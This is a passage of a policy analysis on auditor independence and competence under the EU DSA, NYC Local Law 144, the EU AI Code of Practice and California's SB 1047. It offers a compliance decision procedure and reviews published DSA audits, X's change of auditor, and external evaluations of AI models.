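Under Article 37 of the DSA, E's tests in the past year might count as non-audit services even if the platform didn't pay for them. Recital 8 of the delegated regulation covers tests that a third party performs for the platform's "internal purposes", so the answer depends on who asked for the tests and why. If E chose them as part of its public work and sent the platform a copy of the results, the tests are hard to call a service to the platform. If the platform asked E to find problems before the auditors arrived, E was acting as its consultant. The platform should also find out whether E belongs to an authority that enforces the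 DSA, since that authority might later have to judge E's audit.

Under the EU Code, E's independence depends mainly on whether the agreement lets the developer control E's conclusions. A right to correct factual errors doesn't compromise that independence, but a right to block publication probably does. Early access alone doesn't make E dependent, since the Code requires developers to give evaluators access.

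On 29 August 2024, the day California's Senate passed SB 1047, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models. The bill would have required future audit regulations to be consistent with the institute's guidance. If a developer had chosen the institute as its auditor, the institute would have influenced the rules that decided whether it was independent.

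### Curing the defects of A and C

Candidate A can resolve its problem under the DSA by waiting. Its advice ended on 30 April 2026, so it can begin an audit from 1 May 2027. Replacing the staff who gave the advice would not help, because the restriction applies to the organisation.

This remedy is expensive for A. If the audit runs until 31 October 2027, A must stay out of related advisory work from January 2027 until the end of October 2028, a total of 22 months. A firm that could earn €1 million a year from such work would give up about €1.8 million, perhaps more than it would earn from the audit.

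The platform may not be able to wait either, since it needs an audit every year and each audit period has to start where the last one ended. It could appoint another firm for 2027 and consider A for 2028. It could also split the work, because the delegated regulation's recitals let a platform hire different organisations for different obligations. A might then audit the platform's archive of advertisements while another firm audits the controls that A advised on. The platform would need to show that A's advice was unrelated to the archive, and A would still have to comply with the general rule against conflicts of interest.

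C's head can cure the defect under New York City's law by selling the shares before the audit begins, but delaying the audit without selling them would not help. If the head then puts the €20,000 into a fund that has 1% of its assets in the vendor, the indirect interest is worth €200, which is very unlikely to be material. The sale also removes the main doubt under the DSA.

Replacing the head as leader of the audit is a weaker remedy. The head would still decide on the staff's contracts and promotions, so the staff might hesitate to write something that cost their boss money. The remedy would work better if another department supervised the audit and the head had no access to the draft.

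If the audited company is not listed on a stock exchange, the head may need its consent to sell. The company could then decide whether its own auditor qualifies, so C should complete the sale before it negotiates the contract.

### A decision procedure

A compliance officer can check a candidate in the following order, which puts quick checks first, since finding a disqualifying shareholding may take an hour and checking skill properly may take weeks. If a verdict is unclear, it is safest to treat it as a fail until the officer can settle it with the missing fact or an answer from the regulator.

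1. **Identify the text.** A platform that also develops advanced models may need a DSA auditor and evaluators under the EU Code. It should check each appointment separately, even if the same firm applies for both.
2. **List the connected companies.** For the DSA, include the platform's parent and sister companies. For the EU Code, include the developer's subsidiaries and associates. For New York City, include the vendor and every employer that uses the tool. The city's published answers mention only "the employer" that will use it, which sounds narrower, but the rule prevails over the guidance.
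3. **Check money.** Ask the candidate and each member of its team to declare in writing any shares, loans, fees, grants, credits and job offers from the companies on the list.
4. **Check past work.** Ask both the candidate and the company for a list of earlier contracts, unpaid tests and former employees, and compare the two lists. Go back 12 months for the DSA and to the tool's beginnings for New York City. The EU Code sets no period, but ask about any work on the safeguards the candidate will test.
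5. **Check skill.** Match named people to the particular risks or legal duties they will examine. New York City requires no particular skill, but an employer that publishes a badly calculated ratio still has to answer for it.
6. **Fix the contract.** Make any cure a condition of the appointment, with proof such as a record of the share sale. The Commission's recitals also call for clauses that guarantee a DSA auditor's independence, so include its promise not to sell related services for 12 months afterwards.
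7. **Record the reasons.** For each criterion, write down the date, the evidence and the words of the text that decided it. Where the wording was unclear, record which reading the company chose and whom it asked. In New York City this record matters all the more, because the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection keeps no list of approved auditors that an employer could point to instead.

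## How the definitions have worked in practice

Audits can be poor or missing for reasons that a better definition of an auditor would not fix. An employer may decide that the law doesn't cover its software and skip the audit. A well-qualified auditor may sign a contract that keeps it away from the hard questions. The regulator may never look at the result.

### Local Law 144: few audits to judge

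*Null Compliance* by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) is the best-known count of audits under the New York City law. Its 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and recorded what a job applicant could find. Only 18 of the employers, fewer than 5%, had posted a bias audit, and 13 had posted the required notice about the tool.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Each employer judges for itself whether its software influences hiring enough to be covered. An employer whose recruiters often overrule the software can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An outsider can't distinguish an employer that uses no such tool from one that considers its tool exempt or one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The problem comes from the law's scope, so a better definition of the auditor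 would not have led to more audits.

Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers' discretion could produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 of them get a ratio below 0.8. If all 30 drop the tool or decide that the law never covered it, the 70 published audits will all show ratios of at least 0.8, even if every auditor was honest and competent.

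Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in New York City's audits. The interviewees disagreed widely about who was a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four different roles that auditors played. They concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it did not clearly define the covered tools or the independent auditor. Auditors, vendors and employers therefore settled both definitions among themselves. The interviews don't show how many audits unsuitable firms carried out. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) also lists disagreement about who is a legitimate auditor among the common obstacles to auditing algorithms, along with restricted access to data.

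It matters who the auditor is because the auditor has so much discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor may exclude particular periods of historical data, as long as the employer discloses the choice.

Other complaints concern what the law tells auditors to measure. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe collecting audits while building software to automate them. They reported difficulties with data requirements, data reliability and the coverage of demographic groups. They work for Eticas, which sells bias audits, so they have a commercial interest in how cities write these laws. But any auditor, however independent, would have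 the same difficulties with the same data.

### Enforcement in New York City

New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

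DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The students had run into the same difficulty. Applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain, so a department that waits for complaints will miss most violations.

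The department found one potential violation among 32 companies, so it has had few chances to decide whether an auditor was independent. Words such as "using" and "involved", which decide many hard cases, have therefore probably had little testing. Nobody can tell from this record whether the city's strict bars on past involvement work or whether auditors have ignored them.

The department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, and DLA Piper warned employers in January 2026 to expect stricter enforcement. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed the comptroller's findings, not a new penalty, as the notable development under the city's law. That year the city also enacted *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders research on how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study could show how many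 employers use these tools, and any count of posted audits is hard to interpret without that number.

### Who audits the platforms

The DSA has produced far more evidence, because the platforms it covers can't decide for themselves that they are exempt. The first 19 providers published their audits in late 2024, and a second round followed in late 2025. The accountancy networks EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*).

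Daniel Holznagel, writing for the DSA Observatory, lists who audited the eight social media platforms in that round. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. Only X hired a firm outside the Big Four, FTI Consulting. EY also audited the financial accounts of Meta, Alphabet, Pinterest and Snap, and Deloitte audited those of Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. So six of the eight platforms chose the firm that already audited their own or their parent company's accounts.

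The European Commission's delegated regulation expressly allows a company's financial auditor to perform its DSA audit too. This has advantages, because the firm knows the company and already has systems to check its independence from it. But if the two disagree over a DSA opinion, the firm could lose the financial audit as well, and the DSA's criteria don't address that pressure.

The rules allow any competent and independent organisation to audit a platform, but the work suits firms that can assign dozens of people to an unfamiliar job and survive a lawsuit over it. According to Lawfare, companies and auditors had little published guidance and largely had to invent the process. A small laboratory would have found that much harder than EY did, even if it knew a lot about recommender systems.

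Auditors declare their own independence. KPMG (2025) found that first-round reports generally included documents attesting that the auditor met the criteria in Article 37(3). In BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the appendix for these documents begins on the last of 86 pages. The regulator can hold an auditor to its attestation, but readers would learn more from the total the platform's corporate group paid the auditor that year.

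### What the auditors concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the opinions in the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is a DSA auditor, so it was partly assessing its own market.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion "negative" | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single duties: "positive" | 72% | 79% |
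| "Positive with comments" | 17% | 15% |
| "Negative" | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look severe only because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. If an audit covers 75 duties and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of at least one is 99%. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore more informative. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* put average compliance in the first round at more than 85% of the requirements.

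The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may overstate the improvement. The three percentages for each year add up to 100, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. Suppose an auditor reaches 100 conclusions, 11 of them negative. If it gives no opinion in five of those 11 cases the next year, the negative share falls to 6 out of 95, or about 6%, even though the platform has changed nothing.

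Some auditors became stricter. The share of negative conclusions on the duty to promptly notify people of decisions about content they had reported rose from 15% to 43%. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 but had the highest share of them in 2025. Albert found that only AliExpress and X had changed auditors, so Wikipedia had kept its own, which shows that an auditor can still be harsh after a platform rehires it. The size of Wikipedia's share is less reliable, because its auditor gave opinions on whole articles of the DSA and KPMG counted each opinion once for every duty in the article.

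A third round is now appearing. Scott and Jahangir (2026) noted in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on December 1 that some platforms had yet to publish, so totals for 2026 would be premature. In one early result, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors, one of the most sensitive duties in the DSA, for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify users' ages across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy, but FTI rejected that argument. Pornhub had kept FTI as its auditor after the first non-compliant rating.

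### Opinions withheld during investigations

Auditors often give no opinion on a duty if the Commission is already investigating the platform over it. In the first round of audits, EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook and KPMG skipped six for TikTok, according to Holznagel's list. The skipped provisions included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are the core of the DSA's rules for large platforms. In the second round, auditors were unable to reach a conclusion on the main risk-assessment duty for 18% of services, according to KPMG's figures.

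The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommends this practice in many cases because, it says, the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. BDO gave a similar reason in its report on X, saying it lacked documents explaining the reasons and criteria behind the Commission's proceedings. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

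Holznagel answers that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. EY also couldn't cite a lack of cooperation, since it reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. In the auditors' favour, the delegated regulation requires an explanation when an auditor cannot reach an opinion, so its drafters expected this to happen sometimes. But a regulator nearly always holds some evidence that an auditor lacks. If that justified withholding an opinion, the public would learn least about the duties most in doubt. An auditor could instead give a conclusion based on the evidence it had and state that the Commission might know more.

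According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice by December 2025. A stricter definition of independence or competence would not stop it, because firms that meet the definition follow the practice openly. The Commission would have to prohibit it or set conditions for it.

### X changes its auditor

FTI did give conclusions on duties under investigation when it audited X in the first round. It was the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. Among other things, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, advertising and content moderation affected these risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not produce it.

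X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's continuing investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X hired BDO for the second round of audits. BDO withheld its opinion on the ten provisions under investigation and reached a "positive" or "positive with comments" conclusion on 51 requirements. For 14 others, which had not come up during the year, it examined only the design of X's processes.

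| Duty | FTI, first round | BDO, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Consider how the platform's systems affect risk, Article 34(2) | Negative | No opinion |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | Negative | No opinion |
| Keep the supporting documents, Article 34(3) | No conclusion | "Positive" or "positive with comments" |

BDO still labelled its overall opinion "negative" because it could not test the ten provisions. But the rule it quotes reserves that label for audits with at least one negative conclusion, and BDO had none. EY faced the same situation at Facebook and Instagram, and the reports gave no overall opinion. Comparing platforms by their overall opinions is therefore misleading.

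Albert treats the switch as a sign that a platform can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. The timing makes that a reasonable suspicion, and X could predict from the industry group's guidance what BDO would do. Still, companies change auditors for ordinary reasons such as price, and the DSA doesn't require them to stay with one. The American rules on replacing a financial auditor would at least have given readers statements from both X and FTI.

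The definition of an auditor in Article 37(3) gives a platform no reason to prefer FTI to BDO. It also doesn't address how a penalty affects a firm's "proven" professional ethics. Albert reports that a UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in November 2025 over faked audit evidence, in a case unrelated to X. X had already received BDO's audit by then, but the next platform to consider BDO will have to decide how much the fine matters.

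### Auditors who do not interpret the law

A platform can hire an expert auditor and then agree that the auditor will not use much of its expertise. EY and Meta agreed in their contract that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. According to BDO's report, X is likewise responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks.

The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's threshold starts at seven infringements in a year, after which it blocks the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. He could not find any place in EY's audit of Facebook where EY explained that one of the company's interpretations was inadequate.

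FTI showed that an auditor can do more. It ran readability tests to decide whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language, and it disclosed the standard it used, so readers can dispute that standard if they disagree with it.

The auditors were even more reserved about algorithms. EY stated in its YouTube audit that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. Under the DSA's recitals, auditors should have the expertise to audit algorithms, so these statements raise the question of whether the platforms applied the competence test seriously. Fear of liability could explain the wording just as well as lack of skill. In the second round, auditors gave no negative conclusions on recommender systems, although KPMG noted that many platforms still explained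 too little about how their systems weighted different factors.

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines how the first 19 audits checked the platforms' transparency practices and finds significant problems with verification. Checking these practices is closer to an accountant's usual work than judging a recommender system, so unfamiliar technology can't explain all the weaknesses of the first round. The lack of guidance that Lawfare described may explain some of them, though this should be less of a reason each year.

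### An audit opinion and a Commission finding compared

The pornography site Stripchat was the only service with a fully positive audit in the second round. KPMG inferred this from the conclusions on individual duties, because the audit report did not state an overall opinion. In March 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Stripchat, Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos had failed to protect minors. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission preliminarily found Stripchat in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the Commission considered that asking users to declare their own age, blurring pages and showing warnings did not effectively keep minors out, so Stripchat needed proper age verification.

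The disagreement has several innocent explanations. SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach* (2026) reports that the Commission judged the sites by guidelines on protecting minors that it published only in July 2025. KPMG expected those guidelines to become the main benchmark for audits from 2025/2026 onwards, so Stripchat's auditor probably worked without them. The law requires only "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and reasonable people could disagree about what that meant before the guidelines appeared. The Commission's view is also preliminary, and the European Audiovisual Observatory says a formal decision and a fine may follow if the Commission confirms it.

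FTI's treatment of Pornhub weakens the first of these explanations. In the same 2025 round, FTI judged Pornhub non-compliant on the same duty, as the Commission did months later. The two sites' safeguards may have differed, but an auditor could evidently reach a critical conclusion without waiting for the guidelines. It didn't need rare technical skill either, since anyone with a phone can find out that a site relies on visitors to state their own age. The auditors' conclusions probably differed because of how strictly each read the law.

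A later audit is unlikely to settle the matter for Stripchat. The yearly audit duty no longer applies to it because the Commission ended its designation as a very large platform after its EU audience shrank (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission opened formal proceedings against Stripchat*). The EU's General Court rejected Stripchat's challenge to the original designation in October 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

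KPMG, AliExpress's first auditor, gave no opinion on the company's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks because the Commission was investigating. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for breaching those duties, the largest DSA fine so far (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). AliExpress calls the fine disproportionate. The decision exposed no error by KPMG, but anyone who had relied on its audit would have had no warning of the breaches.

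The European Commission (2026) fined the shopping platform Temu for failing to assess its risks properly. Temu had been a designated platform since May 2024, but KPMG found that it had published no audit report by December 2025. The delay had nothing to do with the definition of an auditor.

### The EU Code's short record

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models only since August 2026. Under the DSA, two years passed between the Commission opening its case against X and the first fine. Four months is therefore too short to expect a contested ruling on whether an evaluator was independent or adequately qualified.

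Outsiders also see less than under the DSA. The Code requires a developer to publish only a summary of its report to the AI Office, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Most public evidence therefore comes from voluntary disclosures by developers and evaluators.

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 is an early example, because OpenAI released the model within days of the Act's duties taking effect. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it would pass almost any financial test of independence. But it disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report before publication. METR added that this had not been true of its other published reports.

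OpenAI had shared sensitive information that it could reasonably want to protect, and approving a text differs from controlling its conclusions. But a developer that can refuse approval can keep an unwelcome conclusion from the public, so the AI Office has good reason to ask what happens when the two sides disagree about a draft. Readers can at least ask the same question because of METR's disclosure.

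OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, and that some decline. It also wrote that payment never depends on the results. This rules out contingent fees, but assessors could still depend on OpenAI for income. To address this, developers could name each paid assessor in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and assessors could publish the share of their income that comes from each developer.

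The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, Peers reports, so OpenAI will soon have to apply two of the definitions, the DSA's for its auditor and the Code's for the evaluators of its models. Platforms designated in 2024 published their first audits in 2025, which suggests that ChatGPT's first will appear in 2027. A firm that OpenAI pays to test ChatGPT's safeguards before then may be a suitable evaluator under the Code, but the DSA's 12-month bar on related services would probably exclude it from the audit.

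### The argument over SB 1047

No auditor ever worked under SB 1047, so only its text and the arguments about it can be judged, and most of those arguments concerned other parts of the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it asked large developers to do the safety testing they had already promised to do. On that view, the auditor's job was to check whether they had kept that promise. This is the best argument for the auditor clause, because a promise that only the developer can check gives the public little protection.

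Opponents doubted that anyone could yet check such promises well. Representative Zoe Lofgren objected in 2024 that the bill relied on safety guidance that did not yet exist. Her objection applies with some force to the auditor clause, which required "best practices for auditors" when auditors of advanced models had hardly any established practices. The bill left the rules to a state agency, which would have suited such a young field, but the first audits were due a year before the rules.

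Governor Newsom's veto message does not settle this dispute, because his main objection was to the bill's scope. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. No definition of an independent auditor would have answered that objection. The first real test of a clause like SB 1047's will come in Illinois in 2028.
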